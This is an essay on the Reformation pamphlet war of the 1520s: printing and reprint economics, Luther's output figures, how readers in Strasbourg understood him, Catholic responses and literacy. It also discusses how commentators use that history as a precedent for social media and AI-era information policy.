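# The Reformation Pamphlet War as a Precedent for AI-Era Information Warfare

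## Luther's pamphlet campaign and the lessons drawn from it for AI

The Reformation pamphlet war was a contest in print over the authority and teaching of the Catholic Church. It began in the German-speaking lands in 1518 and peaked between 1520 and 1526. Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology at the small Saxon university of Wittenberg, and his allies took a dispute among theologians to the public in short, cheap German booklets, which historians call pamphlets or *Flugschriften*. Commentators have since treated the episode as a precedent for social media and, more recently, for artificial intelligence (AI), though they draw different lessons from it.

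The quarrel began over indulgences, Church grants that shortened a soul's punishment in purgatory. By Luther's time people commonly received one, with a printed certificate, in return for a donation. In 1515 Pope Leo X began an indulgence campaign to pay for rebuilding St Peter's Basilica in Rome. Luther objected to how the Dominican friar Johann Tetzel sold the indulgences, and on 31 October 1517 he put forward the Ninety-Five Theses, a list of Latin propositions for academic debate. He sent copies to friends, who paid for printings in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel that December, and German translations followed. The next March Luther wrote that the theses had spread far more widely than he expected, and that he would have stated them more clearly had he known. He wrote his *Sermon on Indulgences and Grace* in German, and printers reissued it fourteen times by the end of 1518.

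By 1520 Luther was attacking the papacy itself. The pope excommunicated him, and Emperor Charles V summoned him to the Diet of Worms, an assembly of the princes, bishops and cities of the Holy Roman Empire. Luther appeared in April 1521. The church historian David Bagchi, in *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion in the Age of Martin Luther* (2016), points out that the Diet required Luther to retract his books, not his ideas. He refused. The Edict of Worms then outlawed him and condemned the printing of books that spread heresy.

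Enforcement depended on local rulers. The Empire was a patchwork of territories, some under princes or bishops and others self-governing cities, and an imperial edict had little effect where the local ruler ignored it. Luther's prince, Frederick the Wise, protected him. In the neighboring territory, Duke Georg of Saxony, a convinced Catholic, enforced the ban. A printer in Wittenberg could therefore openly sell works that a printer in nearby Leipzig could not.

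### A cheap booklet and how it travelled

Printers usually made pamphlets as quartos, folding each sheet twice to give four leaves, or eight pages, of about eight inches by six. A pamphlet had no hard cover, so the title page was also the front. More than half of the surviving pamphlets ran to sixteen pages or fewer, and the average was about thirty-two. Prices are hard to recover, but the best estimate, reported in Mark U. Edwards Jr.'s *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (1994), is one or two pennies a sheet. It comes from Hans-Joachim Köhler, who directed a large pamphlet-collecting project at Tübingen. At the higher rate, a pamphlet of thirty-two pages cost eight pennies, which was a third of a journeyman artisan's daily wage, or about the price of a hen or a wooden pitchfork. An artisan would notice the expense but could afford it. Pedlars liked the format because they could hide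 a pamphlet under their clothing when an official came by.

Pamphlet campaigns were not new in 1517. Emperor Maximilian had used pamphlets to drum up support for his policies, and Dominicans and humanists had fought a print campaign over whether to destroy Jewish books. Luther changed the business of printing. In *Print and the Reformation* (2017) the historian Andrew Pettegree describes an industry that had mastered its technique but still lacked customers. Scholars wanted learned books but were too few to buy them in quantity, and many early printers went bankrupt. Those who survived relied on the Church, whose indulgence certificates were the ideal commission because they filled one side of one sheet and were ordered in thousands of copies by a single client who paid cash. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig had printed the manual for confessors used in the indulgence campaign that offended Luther,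 and in 1518 he printed Tetzel's reply to Luther. But short books in German for local buyers were better business, so in 1519 Lotter sent his son to Wittenberg with a good stock of type to print for Luther.

Luther normally gave his manuscript to a printer in Wittenberg and took no money for it. The printer bought the paper, set the type and printed perhaps a thousand copies at his own risk. Booksellers and pedlars sold these around the town, and eventually a merchant, student or preacher carried one to Augsburg or Strasbourg. A printer there needed nobody's permission to reprint it. He set the text again and, on Pettegree's account, could have his own edition on sale in two days. A copy of that edition could then travel to the next town.

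Sending only the text of a pamphlet and reprinting it locally made sense because carting paper overland was expensive, printing a few sheets was cheap, and copyright did not exist. Publishers of expensive Latin books had instead printed one large edition and shipped it across Europe. Edwards finds that Wittenberg produced only a third of the editions of Luther's works that appeared in German-speaking lands during Luther's lifetime. By the end of 1520, Leipzig had printed 156 editions, Augsburg 125 and Wittenberg 113.

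This free distribution made Luther's texts less accurate. Printers rushing to beat their rivals dropped lines, transposed passages and left errors standing. In a 1525 foreword addressed to his "dear printers", Luther complained that they robbed and stole from one another. Bagchi relates that he could have put up with the theft if they had not ruined his books in the process. In 1524 he had begun marking authorised editions with a woodcut device that was hard to copy. The painter Lucas Cranach's Wittenberg workshop supplied ornamental title-page frames, which gave the booklets a recognisable look and drew attention to the names of Luther and the town. Printers elsewhere copied the frames too.

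### What the counts measure

Köhler estimates that presses in the German-speaking lands issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530. An edition here means one typesetting and print run, so a reprint in another town counts as a new edition. By his figures, which Edwards adopts, 73.9 per cent of the editions appeared from 1520 to 1526, with over 6.6 million copies printed. Average yearly output in those seven years was 55 times what it had been before 1518. Luther alone accounted for about 20 per cent of all editions. Pamphlets also shifted quickly from Latin to German. In 1519 there were about three Latin pamphlets for every German one. By 1521 the ratio had reversed, and in 1522 German pamphlets outnumbered Latin ones nine to one.

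These are estimates. Köhler's project actually collected some 3,000 pamphlets, and nobody in the 1520s counted the copies. The total of 6.6 million assumes roughly a thousand copies per edition, which is plausible, but any error in that figure is multiplied across several thousand editions.

For Luther's own works the ground is firmer, since bibliographers have listed them edition by edition. Edwards's tabulation, which leaves out Bibles, gives these figures for the first years:

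| Year | New works | All printings | Printings in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1517 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1518 | 17 | 87 | 41 |
| 1519 | 25 | 170 | 107 |
| 1520 | 27 | 275 | 235 |
| 1521 | 26 | 174 | 136 |
| 1522 | 45 | 248 | 235 |
| 1523 | 55 | 390 | 346 |
| 1524 | 34 | 232 | 210 |
| 1525 | 32 | 237 | 211 |

Most of this growth came from reprinting. In 1520 Luther published fifteen new works in German, and printers produced 235 German editions of his writings. The table also shows that printings fell by more than a third in 1521, the year of the Edict of Worms. Bagchi concludes that the Edict did nothing to halt the flow, which is right over three years, since printings rose from 275 in 1520 to 390 in 1523. Nearly all of the 1521 drop was in reprints, because Luther published almost as many new works that year as in 1520. Some printers may have waited to see what the authorities would do. Leipzig's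 printers had no choice, and they produced only fifteen editions of Luther in the five years after 1520, compared with 156 up to then.

Other Evangelicals, as supporters of the Reformation were then called, also wrote pamphlets, but Luther's work was printed far more often. Alejandro Zorzin counted the German editions of the eighteen leading Evangelical authors between 1518 and 1525. Luther had 1,465. (Edwards's yearly figures for Luther over the same period add up to 1,521, about four per cent more.) Andreas Bodenstein von Karlstadt, a Wittenberg colleague who came second, had 125, and the seventeen authors other than Luther had 807 between them. Edwards suspects that Luther would be in the minority if every minor and anonymous Evangelical author were counted. Even so, it is hard to think of a later mass movement in which one writer supplied so much of the reading matter. Two in five printings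 of Luther's work up to 1525 were sermons, so not all of it was invective.

The boom faded after 1525. Until then, printers had made almost six reprints for each first edition of Luther's works, but from 1526 to his death in 1546 they made just over three. Southern cities such as Augsburg, Strasbourg and Basel had produced more than a third of the printings, and their share fell steeply as Luther quarrelled in public with southern reformers over the Lord's Supper. Luther kept writing, but for a more regional audience.

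Edwards uses reprints as an indirect measure of demand, because a printer who paid for paper and labour had to believe he could sell the result. He may have been wrong about a single edition, but when he and his competitors kept reprinting a text, the most likely explanation is that customers kept buying it. Because pamphlets spread by local reprinting, a Strasbourg edition is evidence of interest in and around Strasbourg. A petition from the Leipzig city council to Duke Georg in the spring of 1524 supports this reasoning unusually directly. The council wrote on behalf of the city's printers, who said they were about to lose their houses and livelihoods. They could not sell works from Wittenberg, for which there were buyers, while the Catholic treatises they had in stock could not, they said, "even be given away".

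The same petition shows a weakness in the measure. Leipzig's printers had stopped reprinting Luther although the city's readers plainly still wanted him, so a lack of reprints doesn't show a lack of demand where a ruler enforced a ban. Bagchi also worries that historians extrapolate from copies in libraries, which were filled by collectors who preferred famous authors. This could inflate Luther's share and shrink that of his opponents, though the gap is probably too wide for collectors' tastes to explain all of it. Sales also don't show what buyers thought, since someone who paid eight pennies for a pamphlet may have agreed with it, hated it, or never read past the title page.

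### From pamphlets to social media and AI

The comparison with social media became popular during the Arab Spring of 2011, when protesters in Tunisia and Egypt organised online. According to one version, sharing mattered more than the press. Printing had existed since the 1450s without producing a Reformation, whereas Luther's readers recommended pamphlets to friends, read them aloud in taverns and at spinning bees, and sang ballads against the pope to familiar tunes. Reprints, like today's "likes", showed everyone what was popular.

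People who dislike a regime may keep quiet because they do not know how many others feel the same. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has used that problem to explain why unpopular Arab dictatorships lasted so long, and why they fell so quickly once social media let people see one another's discontent. Pettegree has similarly argued that the abundance of pamphlets created an impression of irresistible force. If so, a pamphlet could influence people who never read it. The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, though, because it applies to networks as well as to the press. Printing had existed for seventy years before Luther, but taverns, sermons and travelling merchants had existed for many centuries, so neither was enough alone. Something joined the two in about 1518, and cheap local reprinting is a good candidate.

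Writers on disinformation and public argument tend to stress conflict. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, described Luther's criticisms on the blog Ribbonfarm as the first use of mass media. In her account, the Church and the wealthy lost their monopoly over what reached the public, the Church responded with its own pamphlets, and the struggle to control narratives has continued at greater speed ever since. Carl Trueman, a professor of religious studies, is gloomier in First Things' *Lessons From the Reformation's Pamphlet War*. Trueman is a Protestant and glad that the reformers won, but he doubts that they won by argument, because few people had the training to follow the theology. In his view, the pamphlets existed mainly to discredit opponents, and Twitter serves the same purpose. The large share of sermons among Luther's printings suggests that this account is incomplete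 at best. The World Economic Forum's *This is what Martin Luther tells us about today's technological disruption* (2017) instead stresses that Luther used new technology to spread his request for a scholarly debate, but the debate never took place.

Unlike these three, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, writes about AI, connecting it to the history of printing in his Brookings essay *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024). He argues that the important consequences of printing were secondary ones, including the Reformation, the spread of Renaissance ideas and the scientific method. He also compares Gutenberg's press to open-source software. Anyone with the skill could copy the press's design, and within fifty years every major European city had printers. Similarly, developers have released thousands of AI models that no government can recall. He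 concludes that regulators should concentrate on effects such as fraud, discrimination and manipulation, and rely on audits and transparency more than on control of the models.

His historical example is odd for that purpose. In 1515 Leo X, unable to control the presses, forbade publishing any book without the Church's approval. Wheeler calls the measure ham-handed but thinks it shows why rulers turn to policing the output of a technology that anyone can copy. The Ninety-Five Theses appeared two years later, and the table above records what followed. If anything, the case suggests that output can be as hard to police as machinery, at least when jurisdictions disagree.

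The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose name is often linked with this subject, draws a darker lesson, though not mainly from Luther. In *Nexus* (2024), he attacks what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that more of it brings people closer to truth. He argues that true accounts are fairly rare and hard to produce, while errors and fantasies are easy, so more and faster information will tend to swamp the truth unless a society takes extra steps to favour it. His main example from the age of print is the European witch-hunts of about 1500 to 1700, which Brian Martin, in *AI futures* (2026), quotes him as calling "a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information". According to the summary in *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025), Harari also contrasts *The Hammer of Witches*, a witch-hunting manual of 1486 that was an international bestseller, with Copernicus's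 1543 treatise on the motion of the planets, which sold far fewer copies.

On this reading, print spread delusion well before it spread science. The sales comparison is weak evidence, since hardly anyone could have followed Copernicus's mathematics. Harari understandably prefers the witch-hunts, which are stronger evidence. There was no conspiracy of witches in league with Satan, so a pamphlet about one was false. But a fact-checker could not settle whether the pope had authority over Scripture, either in 1520 or now. Applying Harari's argument to Luther's pamphlets therefore changes the subject from falsehood to persuasion.

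Ada Palmer, a historian of censorship and the book at the University of Chicago, draws a far more hopeful lesson from the same centuries. *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023) counts Luther's Reformation among the advances in freedom that new information technologies made possible, along with the American Revolution and the civil rights movement. Palmer notes that Shakespeare worried about fake news in 1600 and a New York newspaper reported men on the moon in 1835, and argues that we have "always learned to arm ourselves" against each new kind of fake. The propaganda of the world wars looks clumsy today, and Palmer expects the same of whatever AI produces. For Palmer, the danger lies in policy, above all in whether governments protect the people whose livelihoods the technology upsets. Palmer returned to the theme in May 2026 in *How the World Survives Information Revolutions*,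 the first episode of the podcast *A Short History of Saving The World*. The episode includes a segment on why censorship rarely works.

This argument also has a gap, because the fact that people now laugh at the posters of 1916 doesn't show that people in 1916 saw through them in time. If Harari's dates are right, Europe took about two centuries to stop hunting witches. Palmer may be right that societies learn, but they may learn too late to help those who live through the change. A smaller problem is Palmer's claim that the Ninety-Five Theses were in print in London seventeen days after Luther released them. The first known printings came from Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel, and not until December.

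The ReformAItion Institute, a Christian group, urges churches in *The Gutenberg Moment* (2025) to take the lead on AI as Luther did with print. That appeal rests on the popular story that the press set knowledge free. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), the art historian Sonja Drimmer calls that story a slogan masquerading as history.

Each of these writers takes something for granted about the 1520s. Those who cite the six million pamphlets as a reason to fear a flood of AI-generated text assume that volume persuades, but printers may have been supplying a public that had already begun to make up its mind. Those who describe Luther as using the press assume that he controlled what readers received, though he could not keep even his own wording intact between Wittenberg and Augsburg. Wheeler and Palmer both describe the Reformation as something print made possible, but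 print may have instead spread an upheaval that would have come anyway. The bans of 1515 and 1521 leave it unclear whether authorities can stop such a campaign or whether, as in Leipzig, they mostly ruin the local printers while pamphlets come in from the next town.

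## What readers took from the pamphlets

Sales figures cannot show what buyers made of a pamphlet. To get closer to that, Edwards traced what Strasbourg's presses issued in German as the controversy unfolded, and asked what an interested reader there could have learned about Luther, and when. He argues that biographies are a poor guide to this because they explain Luther through letters, lecture notes and table talk that almost none of his contemporaries saw, and single out the books that later proved important. Luther did not publicly describe his theological "breakthrough", the centrepiece of many biographies, until 1545.

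Strasbourg had about 20,000 inhabitants and was the third-largest printing centre in the German-speaking lands. Wittenberg would have been unsuitable because people there could hear Luther preach. Because the method relies on local reprinting, it misses pamphlets that reached Strasbourg from other towns, and Edwards concedes that he loses some precision by leaving them out. But Strasbourg's presses printed most of Luther's early German works, so the missing items are mainly in Latin.

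A more serious limit is that hardly any ordinary readers or listeners recorded their reactions. The evidence comes from people who read Luther and then published something themselves, most of whom were well educated. The study can therefore establish what a Strasbourg reader could have known and how other writers understood it, but we can still only guess how ordinary people understood it.

### First a pastor, then a rebel

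Until the summer of 1520, Strasbourg's printers sold Luther almost entirely as a devotional writer. They issued his sermons on marriage, on Christ's passion and on prayer, his exposition of the penitential psalms, and his advice on how to confess. In these works he told people to stop relying on their own good deeds and to trust God's promise of forgiveness. The first of his works to reach a broad public across the Empire was the *Sermon on Indulgences and Grace*. In it he advised Christians to do good works instead of seeking indulgences, and he did not mention salvation by faith alone. The editors of the fifty-five-volume American edition of Luther's works left this sermon out.

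The early booklets were mild in tone but awkward for the clergy. In the sermon on marriage, Luther wrote that parents who brought up their children well did more than any pilgrim to Rome or Jerusalem. In another, he argued that where there was no priest, any Christian, even a woman or a child, could pronounce forgiveness as well as a priest could. Edwards thinks these works appealed to readers because they raised the religious standing of ordinary people at the clergy's expense.

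Within a few months, starting in the autumn, Strasbourg's presses issued Luther's angry attacks on the papacy: *On the Papacy at Rome*, *To the Christian Nobility of the German Nation* and a German translation of *On the Babylonian Captivity of the Church*. Luther now wrote that popes had defrauded Christendom, that the clergy's claim to be a separate and higher estate was a fabrication, and that every baptised Christian was a priest. Readers of Latin had watched the quarrel grow for two years, but people who read only German met it more or less all at once, from an author many of them already knew as an earnest pastor.

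One early reader seems to have understood Luther much as he intended. Lazarus Spengler, the city secretary of Nuremberg, published an anonymous defence in late 1519, which a Strasbourg press reprinted the following October. He wrote that preachers had burdened people's consciences with rosaries, fasts, pilgrimages and indulgences, and that Luther had relieved them. But Spengler was a senior official, and Edwards admits that the evidence for these first impressions is slight.

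### What his supporters thought he meant

In 1521 and 1522 Strasbourg's presses printed one defence of Luther after another. The authors agreed that Scripture alone should decide questions of faith, that the papacy was a tyranny, and that man-made laws had no place in religion. The authority of Scripture alone was the main theme of the whole pamphlet literature. Köhler analysed the content of a sample of 356 pamphlets and found that two-thirds of them, Catholic ones included, dealt with it in some way.

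The defenders disagreed about what Scripture required. Luther had set out his view in *On the Freedom of a Christian*, which went through five German editions in Strasbourg by 1524. He argued that God's commandments tell people what to do but give them no strength to do it, and are meant to make them despair of their own ability. God's promise then freely gives, through faith, what the commandments demanded. A believer who no longer needs to earn salvation will serve other people out of love.

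Several of Luther's supporters took up his attack on Church laws but missed his point that nobody could fulfil God's law either. *New Karsthans*, probably by the future Strasbourg reformer Martin Bucer, dismissed the Church's fasting rules and other papal laws as human inventions and told Christians to obey God's law instead. The knight Hartmuth von Cronberg and the student Laux Gemigger argued similarly. Their position was closer to that of Erasmus, the humanist scholar who wanted a simpler religion based on the Bible, than to Luther's. Michael Stifel, an Augustinian friar like Luther, did understand the point, and wrote that a good work done in the belief that it was necessary offended against Christian freedom.

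The writers also disagreed about Luther himself. Stifel identified him with the angel of the Apocalypse, sent to expose the Antichrist, and another writer retold his appearance at Worms as the Passion, with Luther as Christ. *A Pleasant Argument*, an anonymous pamphlet that reflects an unusually good understanding of Luther's teaching, complained through one of its characters that the Germans were making an idol of him.

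Edwards concludes that Luther's early support in the Strasbourg press owed much to a misunderstanding. This is hard to dispute as a judgment about theology, but it judges readers by what Luther intended, and they had their own aims. Someone who wanted to end compulsory fasts and clerical fees could find a good case against both in Luther without accepting his doctrine of justification. Some of his supporters in the press may have understood him well and passed on the parts they liked.

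### A New Testament with instructions

Luther tried to correct such readings in his German New Testament of September 1522. He conceded in the preface that the book ought to appear without one, but explained that he wrote it because people no longer knew what "gospel" and "law" meant. He warned readers not to "make a Moses out of Christ", that is, not to treat the gospel as another set of rules.

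Luther continued to guide readers throughout the book. He named John's Gospel, Paul's letters and the first letter of Peter as the books to read first and most often, and called the letter of James, which stresses works, a letter of straw. In the table of contents he numbered twenty-three books and listed four others, including James, unnumbered below a blank space. Edwards counted 298 marginal notes, 42 per cent of them on law and gospel or closely related themes. Among the letters, Luther annotated Romans most heavily, averaging two and a half notes a page. In Romans 3:28, where Paul says that a person is justified by faith, Luther added the word "alone", which is in neither the Greek nor the Latin. He defended the addition as good German. Three woodcuts for the Book of Revelation put the papal crown on the dragon or the whore of Babylon.

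Duke Georg of Saxony banned the translation, and his chaplain Hieronymus Emser wrote a long book to justify the ban. Emser objected, for example, that Luther had written "they are all sinners" where Paul wrote that all "have sinned". The difference mattered because, in Catholic teaching, baptism and confession took sin away, so someone who had sinned was not necessarily still a sinner.

Luther's New Testament was in high demand despite its price. An unbound copy of the first edition cost half a gulden, about two weeks' wages for a baker, yet printers issued some forty-three editions by the end of 1525, or at least 86,000 copies if the average run was 2,000. Not all of them kept Luther's notes and illustrations intact. Fewer than a quarter of the editions had the papal crowns in the illustrations, and one Strasbourg printer moved the marginal notes to a separate booklet.

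Luther's translation soon became the standard text. In a study of 681 German pamphlets, Holm Zerener found that among those citing the New Testament, the share using Luther's version rose from 23 per cent in 1522 to 77 per cent in 1525. Edwards infers that pamphleteers who worked so closely with the text must have absorbed some of the guidance that accompanied it. Many probably did, but a significant number of Catholic opponents also used the translation, so quoting it did not prove agreement. Luther had also given lay readers the text by which, on his own principle, anyone could judge him.

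### The quarrel with Karlstadt

In the autumn of 1524, Luther's former ally Karlstadt had seven treatises printed in Basel, and Strasbourg's printers reissued several of them. The Saxon authorities had expelled Karlstadt, and he blamed Luther. Luther held that Christ's body was physically present in the bread of the Lord's Supper. Karlstadt denied this and called Luther and his followers "new papists", a strong insult because of Luther's own campaign against the papacy.

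Luther could say that his opponents relied on the wrong authority when he argued against the pope. But Karlstadt relied on Scripture, as Luther did, and read it differently. Luther answered with long arguments from the text, but he also compared Karlstadt to Judas and linked him with violent radicals. He began to cite his own record too, though delicately. He reminded the Christians of Strasbourg how reliably he had taught them so far, and described himself as "an unworthy instrument of God".

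A booklet printed in Strasbourg in 1525 gave readers three incompatible accounts of Karlstadt's public recantation. The Peasants' War had driven Karlstadt to seek refuge in Luther's own house, and he had to recant to stay in Saxony. He wrote guardedly that his views were only opinions, and that readers should test them, and everyone else's, against Scripture. In a foreword, Luther took this uncertainty as proof that Karlstadt lacked the Holy Spirit. The Strasbourg reformers revered Luther but leaned towards Karlstadt's conclusion, and one of them, Wolfgang Capito, added an anonymous afterword announcing that the two men were "again one". Capito reasoned that if Luther could accept Karlstadt as a brother, the point in dispute could not be essential, though Luther thought it was.

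### Who was to blame for the Peasants' War

In 1525 peasants rose across southern and central Germany, and princes crushed them with great loss of life. Almost every Catholic controversialist who wrote about the rising held Luther's books largely responsible. Emser made the case mainly by quoting Luther, sorting well over a hundred extracts under five headings. He argued that Christ himself had divided Christendom into clergy and laity, and that Luther had abolished the division by making everyone a priest. He also argued that Luther had taught people to despise the laws of both Church and state, and had heaped abuse on popes, bishops and princes, so that common people lost all respect for authority. Some of the extracts were explicit, such as one from a Latin afterword in which Luther asked why Christians did not attack popes and cardinals with every weapon and "wash our hands in their blood".

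Luther rejected the charge. The freedom he taught concerned a person's standing before God and left worldly government intact. He had repeatedly condemned rebellion before 1525, and he denounced the peasants ferociously.

Edwards thinks the Catholic writers honestly misread Luther. They did not accept his separation of the spiritual realm from the worldly one, so they saw an attack on spiritual hierarchy as an attack on worldly hierarchy too. Events seemed to support their reading. The *Twelve Articles*, the most widely circulated peasant manifesto, went through more than twenty printings in about two months. Its author, a journeyman furrier named Sebastian Lotzer, argued that no lord could own a serf because Christ had redeemed shepherds and lords alike. "Thus the Bible proves that we are free", he wrote. Lotzer added that the peasants did not want to be free of all authority, a qualification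 missing from the Catholic charge.

The peasants also had grievances much older than Luther's pamphlets. The historian Peter Blickle has shown that earlier rebels had appealed to traditional law, claiming only to undo recent changes. An appeal to God's law could justify much larger demands and unite peasants from different territories. If Blickle is right, the Reformation gave the revolt a shared justification more than a motive. That justification was much closer to the one in *New Karsthans*, which set God's law against man's, than to what Luther meant by Christian freedom.

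### Why Catholic replies did poorly

Between 1518 and 1544, printers in the German-speaking lands issued 2,551 German printings of Luther and 514 of all his Catholic opponents together, a ratio of nearly five to one. Counting only Luther's polemics against Catholics, Edwards gives 875 to 514, or about five to three. (His table lists 1,028 such printings for the same years, which would make the ratio two to one.) The overall gap was wider from 1518 to 1524, when the movement was taking shape. In those years there were 1,310 German printings of Luther and 122 of his Catholic opponents, almost eleven to one.

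The Franciscan satirist Thomas Murner was the first to answer Luther in German in Strasbourg, with five anonymous treatises between November 1520 and February 1521. He devoted a section of one of them to the claim that "matters of faith should not be disputed before the ignorant common folk". But by writing in German, he invited lay people to judge the arguments, which he thought they had no right to do. He also had to explain Luther's views to refute them, and a reader who disliked the clergy might well find those views attractive.

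Murner even translated *On the Babylonian Captivity of the Church*, which Luther had written in Latin for educated readers. Stifel alleged that Murner was paid seven gulden and mistranslated the book to discredit Luther, but the printed version is reasonably faithful. Murner apparently believed that people would condemn Luther once they read his own words. Printers reissued the translation repeatedly, and it probably attracted more readers to Luther than it turned away.

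Other Catholics avoided the problem by writing in Latin, as they did for three in five of their controversial works, but this left most lay readers to Luther. Catholic writers also had little money. In 1523 the papal legate Girolamo Aleander proposed finding them paid church posts, but nothing came of it. Regular support from Rome began only under Paul III, who became pope in 1534. Until then, Duke Georg did more than any bishop to keep Catholic writers in print. Church leaders mostly regarded Luther as a convicted heretic whom the authorities should silence rather than debate. In his first advice to the pope on dealing with the Lutherans, the theologian Johann Eck recommended burning their pamphlets and appointing inquisitors, but he proposed no programme of replies.

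Weak demand was also part of the trouble for Catholic pamphlets. Leipzig printers said in 1524 that they could not give Catholic tracts away, but they had good reason to exaggerate, since they were pleading with the duke whose ban was ruining them. At least one Catholic tract, Murner's first treatise, had sold well enough to need a second edition within ten weeks.

### Invented peasants and false title pages

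The invented peasant was the closest equivalent in the 1520s to a fake online persona. Many pamphlets were presented as the work of a poor, unlearned, God-fearing layman, but Edwards finds that learned men, often clergy, wrote most of them. The pretence could make support for Luther look broader and more spontaneous than it was.

Historians once took pamphlets written in the voice of ordinary people as evidence of popular opinion, and later dismissed them as a trick. Bagchi thinks the dismissal went too far. Some women and manual workers did write pamphlets. Among 176 early Protestant preachers whose backgrounds Robert Scribner studied, more than 40 per cent came from poor or artisan families, and many of them also wrote pamphlets. Such men may have known well what villagers complained about. But a reader who took one of them for a peasant was still mistaken about the author, even if the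 complaint was accurate. Anonymity alone is weaker evidence of deception, since authors on both sides had reason to fear reprisals.

In 1523 Luther and his colleague Philipp Melanchthon published a pamphlet on two supposed monsters, the Pope-Ass and the Monk-Calf, and interpreted them as signs of God's anger at the papacy and the monks. According to Bagchi, Emperor Maximilian's publicists had already used this technique when they presented a two-headed child born in 1495 as a good omen for the Habsburgs, whose emblem was a double-headed eagle. Such images are easy to remember, but Edwards finds that most pamphlets had no decoration beyond the title page. Bagchi notes that even there, a printer was more likely to use ornaments from his own stock than a woodcut that suited the text.

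Printers practised a more commercial deception by copying the title-page frames from Cranach's workshop. Pettegree reports in *Print and the Reformation* that the researcher Drew Thomas has found a remarkable number of these counterfeits. The text inside was usually still Luther's. Luther responded to the pirates by adding his own woodcut marks, and Bagchi therefore counts him among the first authors to claim intellectual property. The marks could be used to authenticate the wording, but they couldn't determine how readers would understand it.

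Printers hid Luther's name where it was dangerous. Only two of the thirty-seven editions of his New Testament printed outside Wittenberg by 1525 named him as translator. Leaving his name out kept printers clear of the Edict of Worms and let them sell to loyal Catholics. In France, England and the Low Countries, printers disguised his works as ordinary Catholic devotional books, so successfully that scholars have only fairly recently recognised some of them as his.

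## How far printing spread the Reformation

The church historian Bernd Moeller wrote in 1979, "Without printing, no Reformation". Elizabeth Eisenstein, whose history of the press appeared the same year, counted the Reformation among three revolutions that printing had brought about. A. G. Dickens thought the press important but mocked those who made it the sole cause with the phrase "Justification by Print Alone", a play on Luther's doctrine that faith alone justifies a sinner. Robert Scribner made the more serious objection that most Germans could not read, so they must have met the new ideas in sermons, conversation, songs and pictures.

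Scepticism about print's influence peaked around 1990, according to Bagchi. A standard guide to Reformation research published in 1992 had no chapter on pamphlets or printing, though the volumes before and after it did. Luther's opponents in the 1520s were sure that books were dangerous. The Catholic controversialist Johann Cochlaeus warned that a heretical book could corrupt someone who read it fifty years later. He thought Luther had acquired his errors this way, from the writings of the condemned reformers John Wyclif and Jan Hus.

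### Few readers, many listeners

Estimates of literacy in the early sixteenth-century Empire range from 5 to 10 per cent. Edwards uses 5 per cent for the whole population and perhaps 30 per cent for men in the cities, where only a tenth of the people lived. Pamphlets would have influenced only a small minority if they had affected only those who could read them.

Many pamphlets encouraged buyers to read them to others. In the dialogue *Karsthans*, the peasant hero has his son read to him. In the taverns of Basel, people preached impromptu sermons out of books, and pedlars summed up their wares in short rhymes. The *Passional of Christ and Antichrist* paired brief texts with woodcuts by Cranach, so viewers could follow the argument from the pictures.

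Preachers probably mattered most in spreading the Reformation. Köhler describes a two-stage process in which print first reached opinion leaders such as preachers, teachers and officials, who then spread its message by word of mouth. The Strasbourg preacher Matthäus Zell wrote in 1523 that he had already taught the contents of his new book aloud to more than three thousand people. Edwards estimates that a popular treatise such as *On the Freedom of a Christian* might reach thirteen thousand copies in a year or two. A handful of preachers who had read it could address more people than bought it.

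Scribner was right that most people heard the message rather than read it, but this does not settle how much print contributed, because preachers had to get the message from somewhere. Edwards argues that it ultimately came from print, however many people had repeated it along the way. This is plausible for Strasbourg, which was far from Wittenberg. But a preacher could also have studied under Luther or received a letter from him, and those routes mattered too.

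Edwards also suspects that the literacy estimates are too low, because printers produced so many pamphlets. Bagchi summarises Edwards's argument as six million copies in the early 1520s for a population of 12 million, or 20 copies for each literate person. The division is wrong. At 5 per cent literacy, a population of 12 million had 600,000 readers, so Köhler's 6.6 million copies for 1520 to 1526 come to 11 each. At 10 per cent, they come to between five and six each.

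The mistake goes back to Edwards, whose total of six million is separate from Köhler's. Edwards estimates that 3.1 million copies of Luther's works, 2.5 million of other Evangelicals' and 600,000 of Catholics' appeared between 1516 and 1546, a little over six million in all. He correctly calculates that this is one copy for every two people, but then says there were twenty for each literate person. At his own literacy rate of 5 per cent, there were about ten. The two totals are also hard to reconcile, since Köhler's has more copies appearing in seven years than Edwards's has in thirty.

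Even 11 copies per reader over seven years is only about three pamphlets every two years. At eight pennies each, all 11 would have cost a journeyman less than four days' wages, and some clergy and keen partisans must have bought dozens. The figures are compatible with 5 per cent literacy.

Lists of what people owned may be better evidence that reading went further down the social scale. By the middle of the century, miners in the Austrian Tyrol had theological books in German and Latin, including works by Luther and Eck. But owning a book doesn't prove that its owner read it. Bagchi retells Pettegree's example of Lieven de Zomere, a baker in Ghent who said he had many books by Luther, yet asked a clergyman to read *On the Babylonian Captivity of the Church* aloud to him. Pettegree thinks de Zomere was illiterate and bought the books for the excitement of owning something forbidden. Bagchi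 suggests that he may simply not have known Latin.

All of these totals depend on which pamphlets survived. Survival depended on collectors' tastes and on wars, which destroyed more books in some regions than in others. Some economists have therefore looked at where the presses were instead of counting surviving books.

### Cities with and without presses

In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin finds that cities with a press by 1500, before the Reformation began, were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than cities without one.

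An earlier draft, Rubin (2012), sets out the method in detail. It finds that cities in central and western Europe with a press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than cities without one. This estimate adjusts for population, universities, bishops, self-government, access to trade, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. In the raw data, cities with a press were slightly less likely to turn Protestant, but this comparison is misleading because printers had settled in large towns and bishops' seats, where the Church was strong. Even after adjustment, there was no clear effect in 1530, when one would expect it to be strongest.

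Rubin suspected that these estimates were still too low. The Church had been both the early printers' best customer and the main obstacle to reform, so places where it was influential in ways he could not measure would tend to have presses and stay Catholic. To correct for this, he used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a city had a press but should not affect its religion in any other way. He chose distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had invented the press around 1450. Early printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices or partners, and they kept the mix of metals needed to cast type secret, so printing reached nearby towns sooner. If distance from Mainz had no other bearing on religion, any link between that distance and Protestantism must have come through the presses.

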